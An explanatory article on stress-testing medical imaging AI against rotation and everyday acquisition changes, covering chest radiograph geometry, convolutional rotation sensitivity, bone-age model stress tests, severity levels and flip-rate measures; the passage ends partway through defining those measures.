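# Testing medical imaging AI under rotation and everyday changes in image acquisition

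## What changes between two scans of the same patient, and why the model's answer can change

Medical imaging AI takes a picture of the body and returns a diagnosis, or a number relevant to one. Nearly all of it now runs on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network on a large archive of images that already have a diagnosis, adjusting the numbers until the outputs match. Common uses include screening chest radiographs (ordinary X-ray pictures of the chest) for lung disease, retinal photographs for diabetic eye damage, and brain MRI for neurological disorders. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes robustness as a model's ability to keep its predictions accurate when something perturbs the image, and as a precondition for wide use in medicine.

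Most changes between scans are ordinary. A patient who has two chest radiographs on the same morning will stand a little differently for the second, breathe in more or less deeply, and perhaps be imaged on a different machine. Acquisition variation means all differences that come from equipment, settings, positioning or processing rather than from disease. A radiologist can disregard most of them. Whether a model's answer stays the same depends on how the network computes its output and which images it was trained on.

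### One chest radiograph, from the patient to the model

In the standard chest radiograph, the posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the X-rays enter through the back. A patient too ill to stand gets an anteroposterior (AP) view in a bed or chair, with the detector behind the back and the X-rays entering from the front. Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues (2009), in *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, give 72 inches as the ideal distance for the X-ray source and 40 inches as the more usual one in intensive care.

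The AP direction and the shorter distance both enlarge the heart's shadow. X-rays spread out from a point, so if the X-ray tube is at distance D from the detector, an object at distance d from the detector appears D / (D − d) times its true size. If the heart sits 3 inches from the detector in the PA view and 6 inches in the AP view, the PA picture at 72 inches magnifies it by 4 percent and the AP picture at 40 inches by 18 percent. Doctors commonly regard a heart wider than half the chest as enlarged, and the ratio of heart width to chest width is larger on an AP picture of the same heart, as *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains.

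How deeply the patient breathes in also changes the image. Khan and colleagues show two radiographs of one patient, taken a few minutes apart. After a shallow breath, the middle of the chest looks widened and the lung bases look cloudy, both of which can mean disease, but after a deep breath the chest looks entirely normal. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the effect, but little except technique had time to change.

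*The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* (Sobetwa, Griffith-Richards and colleagues, 2026) gives better numbers on how often technique slips. Two radiologists examined the admission radiographs of 100 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia at a Cape Town hospital and found only 4 satisfactory in every technical respect. Shallow breathing hid the lower lung zones in 41, the X-rays had penetrated too much or too little in 52, and the patient had turned to one side in 80. Lungs looked whiter in patients who had taken shallower breaths. In one zone at the top of the right lung, the white area averaged 0 percent when six front ribs showed above the diaphragm and about 45 percent when only three did. Under-penetrated images were also whiter at the lung bases, where one zone averaged 88 percent white, compared with 49 percent in over-penetrated images. These figures compare different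 patients, and sicker patients may breathe less deeply, so the disease itself could explain part of the link with breathing.

Hospitals keep most imperfect chest radiographs. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023) collects studies in which staff rejected 4 to 15 percent of chest radiographs, while some audits judged 83 to 96 percent suboptimal. In *Call to Action*, 231 of 500 portable radiographs were problematic. In *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), about three quarters of the images failed a check of collarbone tilt and the overlap of the shoulder blades with the lungs, even though the patients could stand and cooperate. A model in daily use therefore gets mostly images that miss some textbook criterion.

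Digital detectors record a wide range of X-ray intensities, so a picture stays readable over a wider range of doses than it did on film. *Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality* describes one side effect, "dose creep", a drift towards overexposure that nobody notices because the pictures still look fine. Software can correct the brightness afterwards, but Dasegowda and colleagues point out that it cannot correct for poor positioning, a shallow breath or a lung that extends past the edge of the picture.

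That software does more than set the brightness. In *Automatic image quality evaluation in digital radiography using for‐processing and for‐presentation images*, Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues (2024) tested a machine that produces two images from every exposure, a raw one for further processing and a finished one for the doctor. To turn the raw image into the finished one, most manufacturers use multi-frequency processing, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail, strengthens each by its own amount and adds them together again. Imaging departments rarely change the default settings, according to *Contemporary research in digital radiography*, and the manufacturer usually does the quality control of those defaults without the hospital seeing it, according to *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*. *Evaluation of image quality in pediatric portable chest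 radiographs* shows how much the settings matter by presenting the chest of the same two-day-old infant under four of them. Noise reduction brings out the blood vessels, and edge enhancement without it makes the lungs look grainy.

Errors can also arise after processing, when the image goes into an archive. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports that radiographs are often stored at various rotations and with wrong or missing labels. Someone may also save a mirrored image by mistake, and *Modern imaging of the pulmonary hilum* warns that a doctor could then wrongly conclude that the patient's organs are on the opposite side of the body from normal.

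Resizing comes last. A chest radiograph may measure 2,500 pixels across, and many standard networks accept images of 224 by 224. Ma and colleagues shrank theirs to 256 by 256. At that size, each pixel blends a block of roughly ten by ten original pixels. The blend depends on the resizing method, where the blocks fall, and whether the software crops, stretches or pads an image that isn't square.

### Turning the picture and turning the patient

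"Rotation" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend. In-plane rotation turns the finished image within its own plane, as when a detector lies crooked under a patient or a phone tilts over a mole. With the centre of the image as the origin, a rotation by θ degrees moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ  
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

Rotating an image in software preserves distances within it, and no structure moves behind another. The image loses only a little sharpness and some content at the corners. It blurs slightly because the new positions fall between pixels and the software has to interpolate. At the corners, some content leaves the frame and empty triangles appear.

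When a patient turns relative to the beam, structures at different depths move sideways by different amounts in the image. If the inner ends of the collarbones lie 15 centimetres in front of the bony tips at the back of the spine, a turn of 5 degrees shifts their shadows relative to the spine's by 15 × sin 5°, or about 1.3 centimetres. Radiologists detect rotation by comparing the distances from the two collarbones to the spine. Unequal distances mean the patient was turned.

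A turned patient or a slanting beam can produce an image that appears to show disease. *Modern imaging of the pulmonary hilum* lists as examples an apparently enlarged heart, a false mass in the middle of the chest, and a fluid collection that looks larger or smaller than it is. But Sobetwa and colleagues found no significant effect of patient rotation on the whiteness of the lungs in their 100 radiographs, although they had expected one lung to darken and the other to whiten. Their coarse five-step scale and the extensive pneumonia in the lungs would make a small effect hard to detect. They also did not measure the outline of the heart, where the geometry predicts a larger effect.

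Rotating the stored image can't reproduce these changes because the depth information is gone. Studying patient rotation requires either repeat radiographs or a three-dimensional scan from which to compute new projections. *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation* used CT scans to produce radiograph-like images, rotating the view in steps of 5 degrees until the border of the heart touched the spine.

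### The same problem in other kinds of image

CT builds its slices from X-ray measurements taken all around the body and expresses each point in Hounsfield units (HU), a density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Although the scale is physical, the values also depend on the conditions of the scan. *The impact of arm position on image quality and radiation dose*, a study of chest CT in small children, found that changing the position of the arms altered the CT values in a test dummy, probably because the arms filter the beam on its way to the chest. Noise changed by only about 5 HU, perhaps because the scanner adjusts its output to hold noise steady. At a common display setting, the eye can distinguish steps of only about 25 HU, but a model receives the numbers themselves, so its input includes differences that no reader can see. The patient's position in the scanner also matters.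 In *Fully automated accurate patient positioning in computed tomography*, Salimi, Shiri and colleagues (2023) built a network to centre patients better, with the aim of improving image quality and dose. Tilting the patient also changes which tissue falls into which slice.

MRI has no equivalent of CT's Hounsfield scale. The brightness of a tissue depends on the strength of the magnet, the receiving coil and the timing of the pulses, so the same brain can have quite different grey values on two scanners. In mammography, the compression of the breast and the angle of the view determine which tissues overlap, and each manufacturer's processing makes the image look different. Skin photographs vary in camera, lighting, distance and angle. A mole has no natural upright orientation, so in-plane rotation is an obvious stress test for a melanoma classifier.

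### From a moved score to a changed answer

What leaves the network is a score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability of disease. Somebody then picks a threshold, and every case above it counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that come out positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that come out negative. The threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it produces makes up the operating point. Take ten patients and a threshold of 0.31:

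| Patients | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four with the disease | 0.88, 0.64, 0.45, 0.20 |
| Six without it | 0.52, 0.29, 0.24, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03 |

Three of the four diseased patients score above 0.31, so sensitivity is 75 percent. Five of the six healthy patients score below it, so specificity is 83 percent. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one. The two groups form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the diseased patient scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

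Suppose the healthy patient who scored 0.29 has a second radiograph, slightly tilted, and scores 0.32. The answer changes from negative to positive, and specificity falls from 83 to 67 percent. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because the patient still ranks above and below the same diseased patients. The patient at 0.88 could drop to 0.60 without a change of answer. Whether a shift of 0.03 changes the answer depends on how close the patient's score is to the threshold, and the number of answers that change across a hospital depends on how many patients score that close.

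The effect is clearer when new software raises every score by 0.03. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but the extra false alarm still occurs. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are stable.

The choice of threshold depends partly on luck. A common method, which Ma and colleagues used for their positioning measurements, picks the threshold that maximises Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). In the ten patients above, every threshold between 0.29 and 0.45 gives the same index. A threshold of 0.31 leaves a margin of 0.02 above one healthy patient's score, while 0.37 leaves 0.08.

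### Why a standard network is not indifferent to rotation

A function f is invariant to a rotation R if f(Rx) = f(x) for every image x, meaning that rotating the image does not change the output. A diagnostic score should have this property. Equivariance is the looser requirement that the output change in a matching way, Φ(Rx) = R′Φ(x), where R′ is the corresponding change of the output. For example, if a network outlines a tumour and the image turns by 10 degrees, the outline should also turn by 10 degrees. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case in which R′ leaves the output unchanged. They also explain that the inner layers of a network should not be invariant, because once a layer discards the position of every feature, the network cannot determine whether the features are in the right arrangement.

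Most image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, a filter, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Because the same filter visits every position, shifting the image merely shifts the result, so convolution is equivariant to shifts. Turning the image is another matter, as a filter for vertical edges shows:

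```
 patch      filter        turned patch    turned filter
0  0  1    -1  0  1         1  1  1          1  1  1
0  0  1    -1  0  1         0  0  0          0  0  0
0  0  1    -1  0  1         0  0  0         -1 -1 -1
```

The patch is dark with a bright right-hand column, and the filter gives it 3, a strong response. After a quarter turn anticlockwise the bright column has become the top row. The same filter now gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, as if the edge had gone. Only the turned filter gives 3 again. Writing ⋆ for the sliding operation and ψ for the filter, the general rule is

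(Rx) ⋆ (Rψ) = R(x ⋆ ψ)

so filtering a rotated image gives the rotated result only if the filter rotates too. Cohen and Welling put the same fact the other way round: a fixed filter on a rotated image acts like a filter turned backwards on the original.

A quarter turn is an extreme case, but a tilt of a few degrees also changes the filter responses. On a patch whose brightness rises steadily from left to right, a tilt of θ multiplies the vertical-edge response by cos θ, so a 10-degree tilt reduces it by only 1.5 percent. But a filter for horizontal edges, which gave zero before the tilt, now gives sin 10°, or 17 percent of a full response. Later layers combine these responses with weights that suit upright chests, and the changes are not guaranteed to cancel. They may cancel well enough if training has produced copies of the same filter at several angles. Cohen and Welling observe that the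 whole stack of responses is then equivariant even though no single response is, and networks built to be equivariant contain such copies by design.

Convolution handles shifts well in principle, but networks can lose this property in practice. To save computation, they repeatedly discard positions, for instance by keeping every second one. If a filter responds only when a small structure is exactly at its centre, and the layer keeps only even positions, the layer's output registers a structure centred on pixel 40 but misses the same structure centred on pixel 41. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that this loss is avoidable when the responses vary smoothly enough for the remaining samples to capture them, a condition given by the sampling theorem. The deep layers of the networks examined in the paper did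 not meet this condition. One of those networks keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts.

Azulay and Weiss moved or resized 1,000 everyday photographs by a single pixel and compared the top answers of six networks before and after. When they shifted a crop of the photograph, the answer changed in roughly 5 to 14 percent of cases. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the figure came close to 30 percent for one network. These percentages do not carry over to radiology, because the networks are old and a choice among 1,000 kinds of object changes more readily than a choice between diseased and healthy. The same mechanism still applies in radiology, and even a slight rotation triggers it, because tilting an image 224 pixels wide by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about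 two pixels.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, start by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and adding a learned code to each patch for its position in the grid. In a 224-pixel image, a tilt of 5 degrees moves tissue near the edge by about nine pixels, more than half a patch. A rib that ran through the middle of one patch now straddles two, while the patches' position codes stay the same. *Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models* (Keremis, Vrochidou and Papakostas, 2025) compared thirty models on ordinary photographs. Transformers generally handled blur and noise in recognition tasks better than convolutional networks did, but both did much worse under rotation and extreme changes of scale.

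A model's answer can also change because it has learned a shortcut, which has nothing to do with filters or patches. Bedside AP images come from sicker patients, so a network can learn to treat the look of an AP image as a sign of disease. *DDxBasis* (2026) tests for this kind of shortcut by comparing the AUROC on cases that follow the usual pattern with the AUROC on cases that go against it, such as diseased patients in the view where the disease is rare and healthy patients in the view where it is common. For the view, the AUROC differed by 0.225, a large gap. A patient who moves from the standing unit to a bed could get a different score from such a model even if their lungs haven't changed.

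For in-plane rotation of the film, the difference was 0.046, just under the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. They then filled in the black corners that rotation leaves, in case the network was using them. The difference was about the same, at 0.051, so the corners do not explain it. Whether film rotation has any influence is less clear, because the two values fall on either side of the limit. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to other content in those images.

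### Everyday variation and adversarial change

The changes described so far happen without anyone trying to make the model fail. An adversarial change is one that somebody searches for because it causes an error. The same 4-degree tilt can be either kind, depending on how the tester chose it. Azulay and Weiss stress that they applied one fixed shift to every photograph and never searched for a shift that would cause an error. Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026), in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate two measurements for the same reason. The first is the average accuracy at each angle. The second, which they call a "rotation-based attack", tries many angles on each image and counts only the answer at the angle that makes the model's error largest. The attack needs the correct answer to choose that angle, whereas a radiographer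 with a crooked detector does not choose the angle this way.

Early studies of rotation mostly looked for the changes most likely to make a model fail. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 percent of their width and height. It tested 775 versions of each picture, combining 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, and counted the picture as a failure if the model got any version wrong. By this worst-case measure, accuracy on a standard collection of photographs fell from 76 to 31 percent. Random rotations and shifts from the same range did less damage, though on some tasks they still cut accuracy by up to 30 percent. The study used networks from the mid-2010s that classified photographs and handwritten digits, and 30 degrees is far more than a detector usually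 tilts under a patient.

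## Choosing the transformations and how far to take them

The people who design a stress test first need to know what varies at the sites where the model will be used, and by how much. A hospital learns little from rotating images by 30 degrees if its detectors are never more than 5 degrees crooked. The designers list the causes of variation, measure the range of each in archived images, and turn each cause into a transformation with its own range. Then they check that each transformation doesn't change the correct diagnosis.

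### From causes to ranges

Radiographers can supply most of the list. They know which room has the old detector, which wards send patients who can't stand, and when the last software update came. The amounts have to come from the archive. Hospitals store images in DICOM, a file format that holds the picture together with details of the examination, such as the machine, the view and often an exposure index (EI), which measures how much radiation reached the detector. The deviation index (DI) compares that reading with the target for the examination:

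DI = 10 × log₁₀(EI / target EI)

A value of 3 means about twice the intended exposure, and −3 means about half. The 5th and 95th percentiles over a few months are reasonable limits for the everyday range.

Entries that people type in by hand need checking. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, two radiologists reviewed the stored labels. They changed the view (AP, PA or side-on) on 3.3 percent of one institution's chest radiographs and the body part on 12.8 percent of another institution's radiographs. A tester who sorts images by unchecked view labels will mix some AP images with the PA ones.

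DICOM files don't normally record tilt, so someone has to measure it. A network trained in the same study sorted chest radiographs into upright, inverted, turned left and turned right with 99.3 percent accuracy, according to Healthcare in Europe (2026). That is accurate enough to search an archive for images stored sideways, provided a person checks what the network flags. If 1 image in 200 is the wrong way round, an archive of 100,000 holds 500 such images. With an error rate of 0.7 percent, the network would make around 700 mistakes, most of them upright images wrongly flagged.

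A network that recognises only quarter turns can't measure a tilt of 4 degrees. A tester can measure small tilts by drawing a line along the spine on a random sample of radiographs and recording its angle from the vertical. If none of 300 sampled images tilts by more than 10 degrees, probably fewer than 1 percent of all the radiographs do. If 1 percent did, a sample of 300 would include no such image only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

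The stage at which a tester alters the image also matters. Lowering the dose makes the finished image noisier but hardly darker, because the system corrects brightness automatically. Multiplying the finished pixels by 0.7 therefore imitates a different display or processing setting rather than a lower dose. To imitate a low dose, a tester should add noise to the raw image, if the hospital can obtain it.

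### When an alteration changes the right answer

A label-preserving transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged, so whether an alteration qualifies depends on what the model is meant to report. Mirroring a chest radiograph swaps left and right, which makes "collapsed left lung" wrong, although "collapsed lung" is still correct. Even for a model that reports only "collapsed lung", the mirrored image is an unusual test because the heart now points to the right, as it does in very few people. By contrast, a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand of the same maturity, so a model that estimates skeletal age should give the same estimate.

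Accidental flips can go unnoticed because some archives don't record the side properly. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm could reduce wrong side medical mistakes* describes a model that could fill in missing side labels in old collections. Many radiographs have an L or R in the image, and flipping the image also reverses the letter. Researchers interviewed by Physics World found that labels on radiographs can mislead a network because some appear more often on abnormal images, and that covering the labels improved its performance. A flip test should therefore cover the markers in both the original and flipped images, since the network may otherwise respond to the reversed letter.

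Other transformations preserve the diagnosis only up to a point. Shrinking an image eventually erases a small nodule. Shifting it can push the lowest part of the lung, where a little fluid collects first, out of the frame. Brightening it can turn a faint shadow and the tissue around it equally white. Testers can find the limit by giving radiologists a mixture of originals and images altered to the end of the range, without telling them which is which. If their diagnoses differ more between the original and altered versions of an image than between two readings of the same original, the range is too wide.

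If a model draws outlines, the tester has to rotate the reference outline along with the image before comparing it with the model's outline, or a perfect model will appear to fail.

### Blur and empty corners in a rotation test

Software commonly fills in the pixels of a tilted image by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. If the new position lies a fraction a of a pixel to the right of the upper-left neighbour P₁ and a fraction b below it, the new value is

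(1 − a)(1 − b)P₁ + a(1 − b)P₂ + (1 − a)bP₃ + abP₄

Averaging softens fine detail and smooths noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, its variance is multiplied by [(1 − a)² + a²] × [(1 − b)² + b²], which averages 4/9 over all positions. Its standard deviation therefore falls to about two thirds of its original value.

Resampling removes about as much noise from an image rotated by 1 degree as from one rotated by 10. Even a 1-degree rotation moves the edge of a 2,500-pixel image by 22 pixels, so the new positions fall at every possible fraction of a pixel. A crooked detector doesn't cause this loss, because it records the tilted chest directly. If a model's scores jump between 0 and 1 degree and then stay level up to 10, resampling is the likely cause.

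The simplest precaution is to rotate the full-size image before shrinking it, because shrinking blends many pixels together and removes most of the blur that rotation adds.

Turning the image by 5 degrees and then back controls for any blur that remains. The anatomy returns to its original position, but the image has been interpolated twice and has lost its corners. If its score differs from the original's by as much as the tilted image's score does, the difference can't be attributed to the tilt. This control is slightly too strict, because the tilted image was interpolated only once.

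Rotating a square image by a quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, so it requires no interpolation and leaves no empty corners. Any change in the score must come from the orientation. But a quarter turn is a drastic change, and a network that fails at 90 degrees may still perform well at 3 degrees.

The corners need a control of their own. When a square image turns by θ inside its frame, the empty share of the frame is

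1 − 2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

or 1.7 percent at 2 degrees, 4 percent at 5 and 7.3 percent at 10. Software usually fills the gaps with black, but it can also stretch out the last row of pixels or mirror the neighbouring tissue. None of these looks like a real radiograph. Black corners can even affect the rest of the picture, since many pipelines rescale each image to a fixed average brightness: the corners pull the average down, and the whole chest comes out brighter to compensate.

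A tester can run the rotation with two or three ways of filling the empty corners, much as *DDxBasis* did with its black corners, and see whether the results agree. Cropping both versions to the largest upright square that fits inside the rotated image is cleaner, because it removes the corners from the comparison. The sides of that square are 1 / (sin θ + cos θ) times the original, or 92 percent at 5 degrees. The crop may cut off the edges of the lungs, so the cropped original needs its own score as the baseline.

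### The bone age stress test

Bone age is the maturity of a child's skeleton. Doctors usually estimate it by comparing a hand radiograph with an atlas, and a large gap between bone age and actual age can point to a growth disorder. In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a contest for software that estimates bone age, and the company 16Bit won. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues published a stress test of the winning model in full in 2024, then summarised it in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (2025).

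They used 1,425 hand radiographs from the contest's collection and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, which was new to the model. On the unaltered images, the model's average error against the radiologists' reading was 6.8 months for the first set and 6.9 for the second, so it was about as accurate on the new collection. They then applied seven types of transformation: rotations, flips, changes of brightness and of contrast, inversion of black and white, an added side marker, and lower resolution. According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the 2024 paper, 15 of the 21 transformations significantly increased the error and none significantly reduced it, a weakness that testing only unaltered images would have missed.

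Results sometimes differed between the two collections. A horizontal flip, a change of contrast and an added letter L made no significant difference on the contest images but did on the Digital Hand Atlas. A site therefore takes a risk if it relies on another hospital's finding that one of these alterations made no significant difference.

Santomartino and colleagues also counted clinically significant errors, those that would change the diagnosis. A child counts as delayed or advanced if bone age is more than two standard deviations from actual age, so they could count these errors only in the Digital Hand Atlas, which records actual age. In that dataset, 57 percent of the transformations significantly changed the proportion of these errors. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* mistakenly reports that figure as a share of the model's readings.

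In an earlier conference presentation, covered in AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), turning the hand images upside down raised the model's average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average predicted age from 135.2 to 97.8 months. The error is larger than the fall in predicted age, so the model must have overestimated some children's ages even though it made most of them far too young. The natural standard deviation of bone age reaches 15.4 months in adolescence, according to the standard atlas figures cited by Pape, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) in *Applicability and robustness of an artificial intelligence-based assessment*. Two standard deviations are then about 31 months, so an error of 45 months would put even a child with an exactly average bone age outside that limit.

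Results from an upside-down hand don't show the effect of a 5-degree tilt, and the conference report gives no figure for a small angle. In the discussion, a representative of 16Bit asked how often images like those tested occur in practice and whether they matter clinically. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the work, conceded that some of the transformations were extreme, but said that a rotated image, or a pair of images in which only one is oversaturated, is not uncommon in the clinic. She added that the milder transformations had also changed both the error and the diagnoses.

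The developer had a point. If one image in a thousand arrives upside down, an extra 38 months of error on that image raises the average error over all images by less than 0.04 months. A small tilt that affects half of all images and adds one month of error to each raises the average by 0.5 months, about thirteen times as much. But the child whose image was upside down still gets a badly wrong answer, and the average doesn't show that. "Not uncommon" is also only an impression, and settling the dispute would require counting how often such images occur in an archive.

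Tests should require the model to give the same answer across the everyday range of image variation. For handling errors, such as an upside-down or inverted image, the software can pass by correcting or rejecting the image. Santomartino and colleagues recommend image quality control and a way to detect images unlike those the model was trained on.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their study. They only spot-checked the altered images. Both collections are carefully curated, so the model may do worse on ordinary hospital images. The results also apply to only one model, which is no longer publicly available.

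A newer model did much better on some of the same alterations. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *A developmental stage-aware graph transformer framework for automated bone-age assessment*, followed the same method with 500 hand radiographs in a paper that appeared at the end of 2025. Their model's average error on the full test set was 4.82 months, and these are some of the changes they found:

| Transformation | Change in average error (months) | Predictions that moved by 6 months or less |
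|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | +0.11 | 91.6% |
| Rotation by 180° | +0.01 | 96.0% |
| Rotation by 270° | +0.43 | 89.6% |
| Brightness × 0.5 | +0.21 | 98.0% |
| Brightness × 1.3 | +0.15 | 93.8% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| Resolution 256 × 256 | +0.21 | 97.8% |
| Resolution 128 × 128 | +5.14 | 45.8% |
| Black and white inverted | +18.00 | 24.4% |

The training images had included flips and turns of 90 and 180 degrees, which probably explains much of the difference from 16Bit's model, though the two also differ in design. So an upside-down hand is not inherently hard for a network. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) likewise reports an error of 5.6 months for a bone age model tested under the alterations used in its training. Cao and colleagues' model did very poorly under inversion, which is not among the training alterations they list. The smallest rotation in their stress test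 was 90 degrees, so it again doesn't show how the model handles small tilts.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to which of these changes matter. Cao and colleagues found a significant change when they raised the contrast by a factor of 1.3, yet the average error fell by 0.04 months. With hundreds of paired images, a tiny but consistent shift is enough to reach significance. The number of harmless transformations is also uncertain, because they write that 11 of 16 did no significant harm, but their table lists 15, of which 9 showed no significant change.

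Pape and colleagues tested hands held at an angle to the beam, using real radiographs from 1,253 children who had both a straight and an oblique view of the same hand, usually after an injury. A commercial product estimated bone age from each view. Its average error against the child's actual age was 11.1 months for the straight view and 11.0 for the oblique one. The similar averages are encouraging, but healthy children of the same age differ in bone age by many months, and that spread can hide changes in individual estimates. The averages also combine opposite changes in girls and boys. From the straight to the oblique view, the error fell from 11.0 to 9.9 months in girls and rose from 11.2 to 11.8 in boys, although the rise could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the product.

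### Orientation in heart scans and position in CT

The effect of orientation depends on the task and the training images. *Sensitivity analysis for interpretation of machine learning based segmentation models* (Ankenbrand, Shainberg and colleagues, 2021) proposes altering a network's input in controlled steps and observing how the output changes. In one example, a network that outlines the heart on MRI was given the same image in every combination of rotation and flip, and the quality of its outline depended heavily on the orientation. A single image can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a network can fail to find a heart that is still plainly visible.

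Sensitivity to rotation is a practical concern for heart scans, because operators angle the slices to suit each patient's heart and different scan protocols store it in different orientations. *Cardiac function assessment with deep-learning-based automatic segmentation* reports this sensitivity in a network that was trained on hearts rotated into a standard position and then given scans in their original orientation. Training a version on the original orientation solved the problem. That version scored 0.94 for overlap with the manual outline of the left ventricle's blood-filled space, where 1 is perfect overlap. This was about as good as the first network's result on hearts in the standard position.

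In chest CT, the more likely everyday change is a shift, since one scan may start slightly higher on the body than the next. In *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis*, Di Piazza, Lazarus and colleagues (2026) tested their CT classifier under shifts along the body and changes in intensity, among other tests. The network groups 240 slices into 80 sets of three, links the sets according to the distance between them, and averages over all of them at the end. Neither the distances nor the average depends on where the chest sits within the stack, which gives some reason to expect stability under shifts.

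Two parts of the design depend on the chest's position in the stack of slices. Slices are grouped into sets of three starting from the first slice, and each set has a learned code for its position. If the chest moves by three slices, the same slices stay together and only their position codes change, except for slices that enter or leave at the ends. If it moves by one slice, every set contains a different combination of slices. A test that used only multiples of three would miss the effect of this regrouping, so the choice of shift sizes matters as much as their range.

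### Levels of severity

A graded protocol tests each transformation at several levels and reports the result at each, because a single setting doesn't show how the model behaves at milder or stronger ones. Testers can use the archive to set the first three levels, with level 1 at the median of what the hospital sees, level 2 at the 95th percentile, and level 3 at the most extreme image in the sample. Levels 4 and 5 go further, to find where the model fails and how much margin is left. The label check has to cover these levels too.

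Cao and colleagues' results show why the extra levels are useful. The error hardly changed at 1.3 times the original brightness but rose by about two and a half months at 1.5 times, so it starts to rise sharply somewhere between the two. Halving the brightness did little harm. The two directions probably differ because the pipeline stretches the grey values of every image to a standard range. This reverses a uniform darkening, but it can't restore the detail lost when strong brightening pushes the palest bone past the top of the scale. This difference is a reason to test both directions.

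Reducing the resolution too far also causes a sharp drop in performance. The model examines each finger joint in a box whose height is 8 percent of the image width. The box is about 20 pixels high in an image 256 pixels wide, but only about 10 in an image 128 pixels wide, which may be too few to judge the joint's maturity.

Level 3 of one transformation is as severe as level 3 of another only if someone has calibrated the levels to match. Some protocols try to do this by setting each level according to how similar the altered image remains to the original. Without a common scale, an average over all transformations depends mostly on the choice of levels, and a separate performance curve for each transformation is more useful.

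Real images also vary in several ways at once. Five transformations at five levels each give 3,125 combinations per image, too many for most tests. Drawing 20 random combinations per image from the measured ranges is a workable substitute. If tilt and underexposure tend to occur together in the archive, as they might in bedside images, the draws should preserve that correlation.

The table below is a starting point for chest radiographs. "Sourced" means a published study used those values, usually on images of hands. None of the ranges comes from a measured distribution of chest radiographs. A hospital should replace the illustrative values with its own measurements.

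| Cause | Transformation | Everyday range | Severe levels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector slightly crooked | In-plane rotation | up to ±5° | ±10°, ±15° | Illustrative |
| Image stored sideways or upside down | Quarter and half turns | none | 90°, 180°, 270° | Sourced: *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* |
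| Different brightness setting | Multiply pixel values | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.5, 1.5 | Sourced for hands: Cao and colleagues |
| Different contrast setting | Stretch or compress grey values | up to 1.3 | 0.5, 1.5 | Sourced for hands: Cao and colleagues |
| Low dose | Add noise to the raw image | DI down to −3 | DI of −6 | Illustrative |
| Patient off-centre | Shift the image | up to 3% of the width | 10% | Illustrative |
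| Low-resolution export | Shrink the image | 256 pixels | 128 pixels | Sourced for hands: Cao and colleagues |
| Grey scale stored the wrong way round | Invert black and white | none | full inversion | Sourced for hands: Santomartino and colleagues |
| Image saved as its mirror image | Horizontal flip, only for diagnoses without a side | none | full flip | Sourced for hands: Santomartino and colleagues |
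| Side marker present or missing | Add or cover the letter | both versions | none | Sourced for hands (adding only): *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models* |
| Patient turned, or a shallow breath | None; needs repeat radiographs, or CT for the turn | – | – | – |

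## Measuring how often the diagnosis changes

After choosing the transformations, the tester runs the model on every original image and every altered copy. The tester records the scores in one table, with a row for each patient and a column for each version of the image. The tester can calculate four measures from this table, and the same model can look stable on one but not on another.

### Four measures

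Let s(x) be the model's score for image x, and let T₁ to T_K be the K transformations in the test. The change in score under the k-th transformation is

Δₖ(x) = s(Tₖx) − s(x)

Testers usually report the median or mean absolute change over all patients. The mean can be several times the median, because a few patients with large changes raise the mean without affecting the median. For a model that chooses among several diagnoses, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) compares all the probabilities before and after the image is transformed, so the difference is zero only if none of them changes.

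A flip is a change in the final answer, which happens when the score crosses the threshold. The flip rate for one transformation is

Fₖ = (patients whose answer for Tₖx differs from their answer for x) / (all patients)

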